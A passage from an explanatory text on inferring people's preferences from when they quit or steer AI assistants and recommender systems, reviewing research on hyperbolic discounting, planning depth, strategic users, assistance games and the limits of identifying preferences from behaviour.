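Evans and colleagues fitted hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs together with preferences. In their simple grid world, a diner walks to one of several restaurants. The value of an action a in situation s, seen from a delay of d steps, is

value(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + expected value(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U is the preference function, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how the person predicts a′. A naive person assumes they will choose with today's discounting, using delay d + 1. A sophisticated person knows the choice will feel immediate when it comes, so they predict it using delay 0.

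In one example, a diner sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. An identical donut shop was closer to the starting point, so the route made no sense for someone who wanted donuts all along. In Evans and colleagues' model, this behaviour implies that the diner is either very erratic or naive. A naive diner must prefer the café, since they headed towards it, but not strongly enough to resist the donuts as they passed.

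Another diner reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop but passes a closed noodle shop. The diner may be a sophisticated person avoiding temptation, or may have wanted noodles and not known the noodle shop was closed. The model weighs both explanations by inferring beliefs and preferences together, so the more likely it is that the diner believed the noodle shop was open, the more likely it is that they preferred noodles. An early exit calls for the same joint inference, because the person may have wanted the letter and wrongly believed that the assistant could not fix it.

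The last example includes three meals, two at a donut shop and one at the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café.

In the first experiment with human judges, 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the café rated explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the first walk and avoiding temptation highest for the second. When 50 people saw the three meals, 54% inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 59%. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split, but it is far from what we would expect if people simply counted meals.

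When the judges had no background on the diner, they favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over time inconsistency as explanations, and the model's inferences matched theirs. Hyperbolic discounting explains these walks only if the two restaurants' values fall within a narrow range, which lowers its probability under Bayes' rule. For the same reason, an analyst should not attribute a single early exit to hyperbolic discounting when a pessimistic estimate of the work would explain it.

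The diners were drawings on a map and had no real preferences to check the inferences against, so agreement with human judges does not show that the inferences are correct.

### Inferring how far ahead people plan

Planning depth can also be treated as a hidden quantity and inferred along with preferences. The probability of an action is then an average over the possible depths:

P(action) = sum over h of p(h) × P(action | depth h)

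A single exit is much weaker evidence of what someone wants when the observer doesn't know how far ahead they plan. Suppose someone declines to start the three-round job application, and the observer initially thinks it equally likely that they value it at 10 or at 4. If the observer knows that they plan three rounds ahead, the probability that they value it at 10 falls from 50% to 14%, with β = 0.5. If the observer thinks they are equally likely to plan one or three rounds ahead, it falls only to 37%, because someone who looks one round ahead would probably decline in either case.

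*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the depth depend on the situation, replacing p(h) with p(h | s), because the same person may plan further ahead at some moments than at others, for example when there is less time pressure. The method first learns one preference function and a separate way of acting for each depth. It then learns which depths best explain what each participant did in each situation.

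Kim and colleagues used data from two computer tasks. In one, 52 people steered a pedestrian across roads within 30 seconds while avoiding cars. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every car. They set aside some maps and traffic scenarios for testing, and measured how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's.

| Model | Pedestrian task | Highway task |
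|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL baseline, full planning horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth throughout | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mix of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of depths, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no preference function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

On the pedestrian task, a model with a single depth achieved more than half of the improvement over the baseline, although it also represents the preference function differently from the baseline. Letting depth vary with the situation accounted for about 3 of the 10 points gained on the pedestrian task and about 4 of the 9 gained on the highway task.

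The new model may improve prediction more than it improves knowledge of what people want. Direct imitation predicted even better without inferring any preferences. The new model and the baseline also inferred fairly similar preference functions, with average correlations of about 0.75 on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway. Kim and colleagues do not claim that either is the participant's true preference function.

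They also checked whether inferred depth was related to personality. On the pedestrian task, people whose depth varied more tended to report less anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but this was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task score. The clearest result was on the highway, where more impulsive people changed their depth more when a car was ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment). The corresponding relationship on the pedestrian task was weaker and not significant.

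But the highway measure was poorly reproducible. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model from a different random starting point, the measure's reliability across runs was only 0.17 to 0.28. Averaging over runs helps, but a measure that changes this much on retraining is not a sound basis for judging an individual's foresight. Neither task involved deciding whether to give up, so it is also unclear whether the method would help interpret early exits.

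### When to leave the simplest model

A constant exit rate is a good starting point because it has one parameter and clearly predicts that the same share of the remaining people will leave after every round. If the share changes, the analyst should first check whether different kinds of people are mixed together. Suppose half of all users leave with probability 0.6 each round and half with probability 0.1. The overall exit rate will be 35% after the first round, 25% after the second and 18% after the third, although nobody's patience has changed. Giving each person their own exit rate may be enough to explain the change.

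The analyst should next compare people who have spent the same effort on similar tasks but have just had different luck. If they quit more often after a failed round than after a useful one, and the draft left by the failed round is no more worth keeping, the analyst should switch to a model of recomputed patience. If people tend to quit at the same total effort regardless of how the last round went, a budget is the better model, and it should vary by task if they stay longer for harder ones. Given the waiting experiments, recomputed patience is the first richer model to try whenever users can learn how an assistant performs.

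A limit on foresight is worth adding if people turn down long jobs but finish the same jobs once someone else has done the early rounds. The analyst can choose between the two forms by comparing jobs of different lengths. A sharp drop in willingness to take a job at a particular number of rounds suggests a planning depth, while a gradual decline suggests a discount factor.

Hyperbolic discounting requires more specific evidence that people abandon their own plans when an immediate alternative comes within reach, even though they have learned nothing discouraging. If they also pay or go out of their way to avoid that alternative, the sophisticated version fits better than the naive one. The sunk-cost term is justified if the same person, with the same work left to do, becomes more likely to stay after putting in more effort.

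Often the log will not contain the comparison needed to tell the rules apart. The analyst should then keep the rules that fit about equally well and infer preferences under each. If they all lead to the same next draft, the analyst can use the simplest rule. If one rule implies that the user doesn't care about tone and another implies that the user gave up on getting the right tone, the assistant should not yet treat the exit as evidence of either.

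## When people act to steer what the system learns

The letter writer has so far looked ahead only to their own effort and to the drafts it might produce. A person may also think about what the assistant will learn. One correction can change how the assistant writes the next five letters, so it may be worth making even if it wouldn't be worth the effort for this letter alone.

Let L be what the person expects to gain later from what the assistant learns. The formula for continuing becomes

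P(continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G − cn + L)))

Suppose a warmer tone is worth 1 in each letter and takes one round to get, with c = 2 and β = 0.5 as before. If L = 0, continuing is worth −1, and the person continues 38% of the time. If they expect one correction to give five later letters the right tone, then L = 5, continuing is worth 4, and they continue 88% of the time. An observer who leaves out L will conclude that a warmer tone in this letter is worth 6.

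L can also be negative. Someone may value a joke in a letter to a friend at 6 but fear that the assistant will then put jokes into five business letters, at a loss of 1 each. Going on is worth 6 − 2 − 5 = −1, and the observer concludes that the joke is worth only 1.

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, point out that developers commonly assume a user's reaction depends on the recommendation and not on the algorithm that produced it. This assumption amounts to setting L to 0. If people do steer what the system learns, a model fitted to their behaviour under one system may fail under another, because L depends on what they believe the system does with their actions.

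### Teaching a system that shares the person's goal

In an assistance game, the person has a reason to teach the robot because the robot's later actions count towards the person's score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

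Suppose θ = 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person acting alone would make two staples. If a robot expects this and sees two staples, it can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. If it started with all values of θ equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.02 at first, but the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50, a gain of 4.1.

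By the same calculation, making one of each is the best choice whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot then concludes that θ is exactly 0.5, which is usually slightly wrong, but it still chooses the production plan that suits the person best.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated teaching on a grid with 500 randomly drawn preference functions. A demonstrator who followed their own preferences went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who aimed to teach also visited other valuable places, and the robot then inferred the preferences more accurately and got more reward when it acted alone. These simulated demonstrators knew how the robot learned, which real users know only roughly.

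### Should the system assume that people are teaching?

A robot can take people literally, assuming that they simply pursue their preferences, or it can assume that they choose their actions to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares the two assumptions using a robot that needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person walks on the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

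Suppose the robot initially thinks the two rules are equally likely and sees someone on the pavement. The probability that grass is allowed falls to one third if the robot assumes a literal person, and to zero if it assumes a teacher. The first conclusion is too weak if the person was teaching, but the second is far too strong if they just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot share a payoff, the second mistake is at least as bad as the first. The table ranks the four combinations from best to worst, though some may tie.

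| | Person teaches | Person acts literally |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes teaching | 1st | 4th |
| Robot assumes literal behaviour | 2nd | 3rd |

The proof compares each rank with the next. First place is at least as good as second because a robot that correctly assumes the person is teaching responds as well as possible to a teacher. Second place, where the person teaches a literal robot, is at least as good as third, where the person doesn't teach it, because the proof assumes that the person's teaching never makes things worse. Third is at least as good as fourth because a robot that correctly assumes the person is behaving literally responds as well as possible to a literal person.

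Closing the window on a draft is like taking the pavement. Suppose an assistant thinks a person is equally likely to be happy with the tone or to want a warmer one, which would be worth 1 to them. With the numbers above, a person who is happy with the tone stops 73% of the time. Someone who wants it warmer stops 62% of the time if they think only of this letter, but 12% of the time if they also want to teach the assistant for five later letters. After a silent exit, an assistant that assumes people act literally, thinking only of this letter, puts the chance that the person wanted a warmer tone at 46%. An assistant that assumes people are teaching it puts the chance at 14%, because it expects a dissatisfied person to speak up. Many dissatisfied people don't bother, and this second assistant will count them as satisfied.

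Milli and Dragan also used data on 60 people from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible preference functions. One group earned points only from their own moves. The experimenters told the other group that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would also receive the learner's points.

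As the proof predicts, the robot did worse when it mistook literal people for teachers than when it mistook teachers for literal people. Even with people who were trying to teach, assuming they were literal gave slightly more accurate results, though the difference was not significant. One reason is that only 70% of these people fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mix, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot's accuracy, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways. A model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour predicted people's moves much better but did not improve the inferred preferences.

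The literal assumption is therefore the safer default when the person benefits from the system's learning. It can still exaggerate how much a teacher cares, as in the first example, where the observer infers 6 instead of 1. The exaggeration is harmless if the assistant only needs to know that the person prefers a warm tone. But if a warmer letter also takes longer to write, the assistant might impose a delay that the person values at −3 for an improvement they value at 1. Someone who foresaw this would correct less, and Milli and Dragan assume in their proof that people do not teach in ways that backfire.

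### Steering a system that maximises attention

The system's goal may differ from the person's. A chatbot company that charges for each call earns more from a long conversation, even when the engineer asking the question wants a quick answer. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead people must look to steer a system that maximises the time they spend on it. Each round of the model goes as follows:

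1. The algorithm offers an item.
2. A deliberate process in the person's mind decides whether to accept it.
3. If the person accepts, an impulsive process decides how long they stay with it.
4. The algorithm updates its estimate of what kind of person this is from whether they accepted, and chooses the next item to maximise attention.

The person commits to a way of accepting and refusing items, and the algorithm responds as well as it can. Shirali assumes that the algorithm has enough past data to know how often each kind of person accepts each item.

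Suppose tempting item A holds a person's attention for 10 steps on average and item B holds it for 4, but the person gets more out of B. They always accept B, so offering it yields 4 steps. If they accept A with probability f, offering it yields 10f steps on average. B yields more only if 10f < 4, so the person must accept A less than 40% of the time. Someone who accepts A half the time gives up half the value they would get from it without making B the better offer, because A still yields 5 steps.

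In Shirali's notation, the average time spent on an item is 1/α, and the condition is

f(A) < α(A)/α(B) = (1/10)/(1/4) = 0.4

The condition is enough once the algorithm has identified a user as someone who prefers B. At the start of a session it hasn't, so its first offer depends on the other users. Suppose they prefer A and accept everything, and the algorithm considers only the next item. Even if everyone who prefers B always refuses A, the algorithm will offer B first only if they make up more than 60% of users. If those who prefer A also refuse B, the required share rises to about 71%.

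### The critical horizon

If too few people prefer B to change the first offer, the algorithm offers everyone A first. People who prefer A never refuse it, so anyone who refuses reveals that they prefer B, and the algorithm switches to B. That person gives up one helping of A in return for B from then on.

Suppose A is worth 8 to this person and B is worth 10, and they discount each later item by γ. Accepting A every time is worth 8/(1 − γ). Refusing it once and then receiving B is worth 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ > 8/10. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) items, which must satisfy

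1/(1 − γ) > r(B)/(r(B) − r(A)) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

where r is the value of an item to the person. Someone with a shorter horizon accepts A every time. Over 20 items they get 160, while someone who refuses once gets 190, and the gap grows by 2 with every further item. The required horizon also grows as the two values get closer. If A were worth 9.5, it would be 20 items.

A literal observer misunderstands both people. The person with the short horizon looks exactly like someone who prefers A, and the person with the long horizon seems to dislike A, although they value it at 8.

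The discount factor can also represent the chance that the person will stay for the next item. Someone who has a 25% chance of leaving after each item has γ = 0.75 and an effective horizon of 4, so they accept A. People who expect to quit soon have less reason to steer, so their behaviour may look more like approval.

### How a small costly signal helps

Suppose the platform adds a button that people can press to show they aren't interested. Pressing it takes effort worth 0.4 and brings no direct benefit. Without the button, the person can reveal their preference only by refusing A, which means giving up its value of 8. With the button, they can press it and still accept A just under 40% of the time, which is worth about 3.2. If they accepted A 40% of the time or more, the algorithm would keep offering it even after the press revealed that they prefer B.

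For the person with γ = 0.75, accepting A every time is worth 8/0.25 = 32. Refusing it outright is worth 7.5/0.25 = 30, so they don't steer. Pressing the button and partly accepting A is worth 3.2 − 0.4 + 30 = 32.8, so now they do. The critical horizon falls from 5 items to

[r(B) − (r(A) × α(A)/α(B) − c)] / [r(B) − r(A)] = [10 − (3.2 − 0.4)] / 2 = 3.6

where c is now the cost of the signal.

This result applies when the algorithm chooses the first item and the people who prefer B are too few to change that choice by refusing A. The signal must also cost less than r(A) × α(A)/α(B), which is 3.2 here. Shirali assumes that people know what each item is worth to them, always accept their favourite, and neither refuse nor press the button when doing so would not steer the algorithm away from the item. The theorems cover two kinds of item, and only testing could show whether a real button would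 shorten the horizon by this much.

### Evidence that people steer

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour when they have a reason to steer what a system learns, in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people online to use a music player they had built, and analysed 657 after excluding technical failures, failed attention checks and extreme values. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from better or worse recommendations.

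The researchers told a random half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They told the others that the study was about what music people in general like. Only the first group therefore had future recommendations to influence.

Before the second session, they also randomly gave participants one of three descriptions of the algorithm. One group heard that it would give more weight to likes and dislikes than before, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and the third heard nothing about how it learned. The table shows the main effects, with standard errors in brackets where Cen and colleagues give them.

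| What participants heard | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes matter more | No information | 2.9 more likes and dislikes (0.7) |
| Listening time matters more | No information | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes (0.7) |
| Personal recommendations will follow | General study of taste | 3.6 more likes and dislikes (0.7) |
| Personal recommendations will follow | General study of taste | 3.0 more skips within five seconds (0.97) |
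| Personal recommendations will follow | General study of taste | 6.9 more clicks on other controls (2.6) |

Participants who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who heard that listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song.

Skipping a song is a form of early exit. Both groups heard songs from the same pool, but the people who expected recommendations left songs sooner. Cen and colleagues suggest that they were sorting through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback. An observer who treated every skip as equally strong evidence of dislike would conclude that this group liked the music less.

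Participants may also have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that participants also changed behavior that their instructions hadn't mentioned. Clicks on the other controls increased, and the group told about listening time gave fewer likes. Compliance is therefore unlikely to explain all the results.

Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction between how the algorithm was described and whether people expected recommendations. This result fits the steering account less well, because people who adapt to the algorithm to get better recommendations should respond more to its description when they expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues suggest that people brought habits from real music services, where they had learned to treat likes as the most effective signal. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that beliefs and incentives each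 change behaviour, but weaker evidence that people combine them as a full strategic calculation requires.

Expecting recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants described deliberately steering the platforms they normally use, for example by keeping separate accounts for different moods.

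*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) expects users to behave mostly non-strategically, and any steering to be limited and often cooperative, such as helping a favourite creator. The later music experiment suggests that steering is more common than this, but giving more likes is a simple tactic, and the experiment does not show that people can work out something like Shirali's 40% threshold.

### Exaggerating differences from other people

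People may have reason to distort their behaviour even when the system shares their goal. In a survey of TikTok users reported in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023), nearly 60% said they actively tried to influence what the platform would show them. One watched videos in the "correct" category to the end even when they weren't interested. Another pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't enjoy, to get away from darker content.

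In Haupt and colleagues' model, the system first sets a rule for turning what people watch into recommendations. New users, who know the rule, then choose what to watch from a varied selection, and the system bases its recommendations on their choices. What people watch varies randomly around what they intend to watch, so the system may mistake one kind of user for another.

A user may like both comedy, which nearly everyone enjoys, and hiking videos, which few people watch. If they watch comedy, the system may classify them as a typical user and stop showing them hiking. To prevent this, they may skip comedy they would have enjoyed and sit through hiking videos they find dull. An observer who assumes that people watch only what they enjoy would conclude that this user dislikes comedy and loves every hiking video.

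Haupt and colleagues show that people in their model exaggerate their differences from other groups in this way, and that minority members may avoid mainstream content entirely. One person's steering can also leave others in the same group worse off. This does not contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, which concerns one person and one robot with the same payoff. In Haupt and colleagues' model, many people share a system, and each considers only their own recommendations.

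Honest behaviour may not serve a minority well either. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) studies a system that learns a few broad patterns from everyone's ratings and explores little. If most users prefer popular items and a minority prefers niche ones, the system can drop the minority's pattern and lose little overall accuracy. When everyone rates truthfully, the majority then gets good recommendations but the minority gets poor ones.

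Haupt and colleagues propose that the system could recommend minority content more often, start new users on distinctive content that they will probably still enjoy, or promise not to base recommendations on mainstream content. The promise is especially useful for inferring preferences because, if people believe it, L is 0 for mainstream content, and whether they watch a comedy once again depends on whether they want to.

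### Whether a system can learn from a strategic partner

When people choose their actions to influence a learner, the learner may not gain from watching them, even over many rounds. Suppose a buyer values an item at either 10 or 4, and the seller asks 9 but permanently lowers the price to 3 after a refusal. Over ten rounds, a buyer who values the item at 10 gains 10 by always paying 9, but 63 by refusing once and then buying nine times at 3. A buyer who values it at 4 also refuses to pay 9, so the seller cannot infer the buyer's value from the refusal.

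A seller facing a patient, strategic buyer whose valuation stays the same cannot earn more by adjusting the price than by charging the best fixed price. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) extends the worry beyond pricing with an impossibility result. It studies two players who repeat the same game, where one knows all the payoffs and the other has only partial information. Each player chooses a strategy for the whole series, and the paper considers pairs of strategies where neither player would gain by changing their own. The benchmark is what a player could earn by committing to a strategy if they knew the game and the other player responded as well as possible.

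The informed player can always reach this benchmark in some stable pair of strategies. But Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct a set of games in which the less informed player cannot reach it on average in any stable pair. Either the informed player's actions reveal too little, or the informed player would have a reason to start hiding what they reveal if the learner used it. The learner may even work out which game it is playing and still be unable to benefit from knowing. Earlier studies reached more optimistic conclusions largely because they assumed a partner who did not plan ahead as well as the learner did.

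Albert and colleagues reply that such cases are unusual, and they regard pricing as an anomaly. In their model, a leader commits in advance to a policy that can change with the follower's behaviour. The follower knows his own payoffs and plans ahead, and both players discount the future equally. When payoffs are random, the probability that the leader can gain from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible kinds of follower grows.

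The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions and ask different questions.

| | Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Albert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Neither player can gain by changing strategy | The leader commits first and cannot change policy later |
| What counts as success | Earning as much as if the learner knew the game | Earning more than the best policy that never adapts |
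| Range of the claim | Some games defeat the learner | Learning helps in most games with random payoffs and many kinds of follower |

Albert and colleagues' learner has an easier target because it can beat a fixed policy while earning less than it would with full knowledge. They show that its gain does not come solely from commitment, though commitment still matters. They point to earlier work on the ratchet effect, in which a worker holds back because a good result would lead the employer to demand more next time.

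A company that retrains its assistant on user logs whenever this looks profitable may struggle to make a believable promise about how it will use them. People's interests are not random either, since users of the same platform may all want to hide the same thing, such as how much they would pay or how easily a video distracts them. The 2025 result is therefore a reason not to assume that learning from strategic people is hopeless, but it does not show how likely learning is to succeed in a particular product.

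Both papers also measure what the learner earns, which is different from whether it has inferred the other player's preferences correctly. In the letter example, the person usually benefits when the assistant understands what they want, so taking their corrections literally is a reasonable start. If the company earns more from longer conversations, the analyst should also consider that a user who leaves quickly may be refusing a tempting reply to discourage more like it.

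## What quitting can and cannot reveal about preferences

Suppose the letter writer isn't trying to steer the assistant, so L = 0, and an analyst can watch them decide whether to continue as many times as necessary. Sampling error then disappears, and the remaining question is identification, meaning whether unlimited data of this kind would single out one preference function. If the data rule out some preference functions but leave several, economists call this partial identification.

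Under the noisy-rational formula, a quitting rate gives the analyst a single number, the log-odds of continuing: ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(G − cn). Everyone in this table continues 27% of the time, so the log-odds are −1 for all of them, including Person A, who badly wants the letter and expects six rounds.

| β | G | c | n | β(G − cn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
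| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

When a person quits, the analyst learns only that continuing is worth less to them than stopping. A strong preference with a lot of expected effort looks the same as a weak preference with little expected effort. Another million letters would measure the 27% more precisely but would not change the table.

### Adding a second condition

Now suppose the analyst credibly tells A that three rounds remain instead of six. A continues 88% of the time, and the log-odds rise from −1 to 2:

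β(G − 6c) = −1

β(G − 3c) = 2

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 3βc = 3, so βc = 1 and βG = 5. Dividing βG by βc cancels β and gives G/c = 5, so the finished letter is worth five rounds of effort to A.

Person B expects two rounds and continues 62% of the time. If B hears that only one round remains, the rate rises to 82% and the log-odds rise from 0.5 to 1.5. The same calculation gives G/c = 2.5. The observer who assumed everyone expected two rounds had ranked B's desire for the letter above A's, and the second condition reverses that ranking.

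The new ranking holds only if a round is as much trouble for A as for B. Someone with β = 1, c = 1 and G = 5 would produce the same two rates as A, but would want the letter no more than B does. Comparing people therefore requires a common unit, such as minutes or money. Comparing two things that one person wants is easier, because the same rounds of effort can measure both.

A second condition also helps distinguish the three readings of a silent exit introduced earlier. In this condition, each person is told that one more round will finish the job. The satisfied person and the indifferent person already expected that, so they still continue 27% and 38% of the time. The discouraged person had expected four rounds, so their chance of continuing rises from 27% to 88%.

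### What the calculation takes for granted

The analyst has to know what A expects. If A doubts the promise and expects four rounds instead of three, A continues 73% of the time, and an analyst who still assumes three will estimate G/c = 4.5. An error that affects both conditions distorts the estimate more. If A always expects two more rounds than the analyst thinks, the letter is worth seven rounds to A, but the analyst still estimates five.

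A's preferences must also stay the same when the number of rounds changes. Hearing that only three rounds remain may improve A's opinion of the assistant and lead A to expect a better letter. If this raises G to 12 in the second condition, the analyst calculates 5.25.

The calculation also assumes that quitting is worth zero. Suppose the current draft is worth 4 to A and the finished letter 14. Because the gap is 10, A behaves as before, and the analyst correctly concludes that the improvement is worth five rounds. If a crash then destroys the draft, A would accept up to seven rounds for a finished letter, so a prediction of five would be too low.

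With two conditions and two unknowns, the formula always fits perfectly, so the fit cannot reveal a false assumption. A third condition sometimes can, because it tests a prediction. With four rounds left, the formula predicts that A will continue 73% of the time, and a very different rate would show that an assumption is wrong. But the third condition would not reveal that A always expects two extra rounds, because the extra rounds shift every condition equally.

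### Recovering costs from several environments

An analyst can learn something about preferences without knowing when people stopped. In the inverse stopping problem that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy study, the analyst sees the true state of affairs and the person's final choice, but not what information the person gathered or how long it took.

Suppose someone checks an assistant's drafts for errors before deciding whether to send them. They make the wrong decision on 5% of letters to clients and 20% of letters to friends. Let s be the cost of a wrong decision and C the average effort of checking. If the person has no reason to swap the two ways of checking, then

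0.05 × s(client) + C(client) ≤ 0.20 × s(client) + C(friend)

0.20 × s(friend) + C(friend) ≤ 0.05 × s(friend) + C(client)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the effort and leaves s(client) ≥ s(friend). A mistake in a client's letter therefore matters to this person at least as much as one in a friend's letter, but it could matter twice or ten times as much. The extra effort that goes into clients' letters is between 0.15 × s(friend) and 0.15 × s(client).

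Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's theorem, which builds on work by the economists Caplin and Dean, extends this reasoning to any finite number of environments. There must be at least two environments, with different costs of stopping but the same cost of continuing and the same quality of information. Even unlimited data yield only a set of possible costs, which shrinks as environments are added. For cases where the analyst also knows the cost of continuing, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy describe a way to choose one estimate from the set, which recovers the costs of wrong decisions with up to 95% accuracy.

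The theorem first tests whether any set of costs would make the observed choices the best ones, rather than assuming that they are. The paper also explains how to allow for choices that fall short of the best by an unknown amount. The analyst can compare each strategy only with those the person used in the other environments, so someone who passes the test may still have overlooked a better one.

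### Separating patience from payoffs

Telling A that fewer rounds remain also makes A expect the finished letter sooner, which matters if A discounts later outcomes. The three-round job application from earlier is worth 10 to someone with γ = 0.9 and takes an effort of 2 per round. For that person, continuing is worth 1.87 with three rounds left, 4.30 with two and 7.00 with one.

Someone with γ = 0.5 can attach exactly the same values to continuing, but only if the application is worth 18 to them and the three rounds take efforts of 0.28, −0.80 and 2. The negative effort means that they mildly enjoy the middle round. We cannot distinguish the two people from any record of who quits this task and when.

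The analyst can separate them by assuming that every round takes the same effort. The drop in value between two rounds left and three, divided by the drop between one and two, then equals the discount factor:

γ = (4.30 − 1.87) / (7.00 − 4.30) = 0.9

The noise parameter cancels, so the analyst can use log-odds directly. The method works because the number of rounds left changes how far away the reward is but not how much effort the present round takes. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without some restriction, choices alone cannot separate discounting from payoffs, a standard result in economics associated with Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also cite Rust's work to justify why they need several environments.

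Even when people face a deadline, the timing of their choices may not reveal how much they discount the future. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) studies a person who decides each day whether to do a task whose net benefit varies randomly. The person may be a quasi-hyperbolic discounter, who gives everything after the present an extra discount. In the model, the chance of doing the task, if it is still undone, rises towards the deadline. But any such rising pattern is consistent with any degree of discounting, given some distribution of daily benefits, provided the person either foresees their own impatience fully or doesn't foresee it at all.

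A two-day case shows how this can happen. Suppose doing the task is worth 10 on a good day (30% of days), 1 on a middling day (20%) and −1 on a bad day (50%). To a patient person, waiting for the second day is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2, which is more than 1, so they wait on a middling first day. Someone who counts tomorrow at half its value also waits, since 1.6 is more than 1. Both do the task on the first day 30% of the time. If they wait, they do it on the second day half the time.

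Someone who values tomorrow at a quarter of today would not wait on a middling day worth 1. If that day were worth only 0.5, this person would wait too, and would produce the same figures. Steinhardt and Evans designed Alice to be a procrastinator, but an observer who saw only when many people like her finished could equally suppose that they were waiting for a convenient day.

### When the person's plans are inconsistent

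A further problem is that under hyperbolic discounting, preferences no longer determine what the person should do. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit at the step after that is worth 30. With a discount of 1/(1 + d) for a delay of d steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1.

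A resolute person joins the gym and exercises as planned. A naive person joins but then goes home instead of exercising, while a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. All three have the same preferences, but the sophisticated person looks like someone with no interest in the gym.

Even if we know whether a person is naive or sophisticated, and exactly how they discount, we can't fully infer their preferences from their behaviour. For noisy versions of both models, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour reveals how much better one action is than another in each situation, as the person sees it at that moment. It doesn't reveal how much of that advantage comes now and how much comes later.

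Different preferences can lead a person to quit equally often, which matters when an assistant helps them by a more patient standard than their own. Suppose one more round produces a finished letter at the next step, and the person halves the value of anything that comes then. If the round is worth −2 to them and the letter is worth 6, going on is worth −2 + 6/2 = 1. If they instead enjoy the round, at 3, and dislike the finished letter, at −4, going on is worth 3 − 4/2 = 1. They continue equally often in both cases. Without discounting, the totals are 4 and −1, so a patient adviser would recommend continuing in the first case and quitting in the second.

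According to Skalse and Abate's most widely applicable theorem, any preference function has an alternative of this kind, which fits the behaviour perfectly but has a different best course of action under ordinary discounting. The theorem covers tasks that are certain to end and that contain at least one situation the person's actions can make more or less likely, except where the two kinds of discounting shrink the next outcome by the same proportion. It establishes that a misleading alternative exists, but that alternative may be odd, such as one in which the person enjoys corrections and dislikes good letters. Ruling it out requires knowledge about people that can't be obtained from their choices.

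### Can simplicity separate preferences from irrationality?

The calculations so far took a human model as given. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an analyst could instead learn both the human model and the preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a preference function paired with a planner, their term for the human model. They assume the analyst already knows what the person would do in every situation.

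Even then, any preference function can fit the behaviour, because there is always some planner that would produce that behaviour from it. Here are five explanations of the same corrections and exits.

| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| A warm letter, with little effort | Weighs gains against expected effort, with some biases |
| To do exactly what they did at each moment | Always takes the most wanted action |
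| To avoid exactly what they did at each moment | Always takes the least wanted action |
| Nothing | Behaves this way whatever they want |
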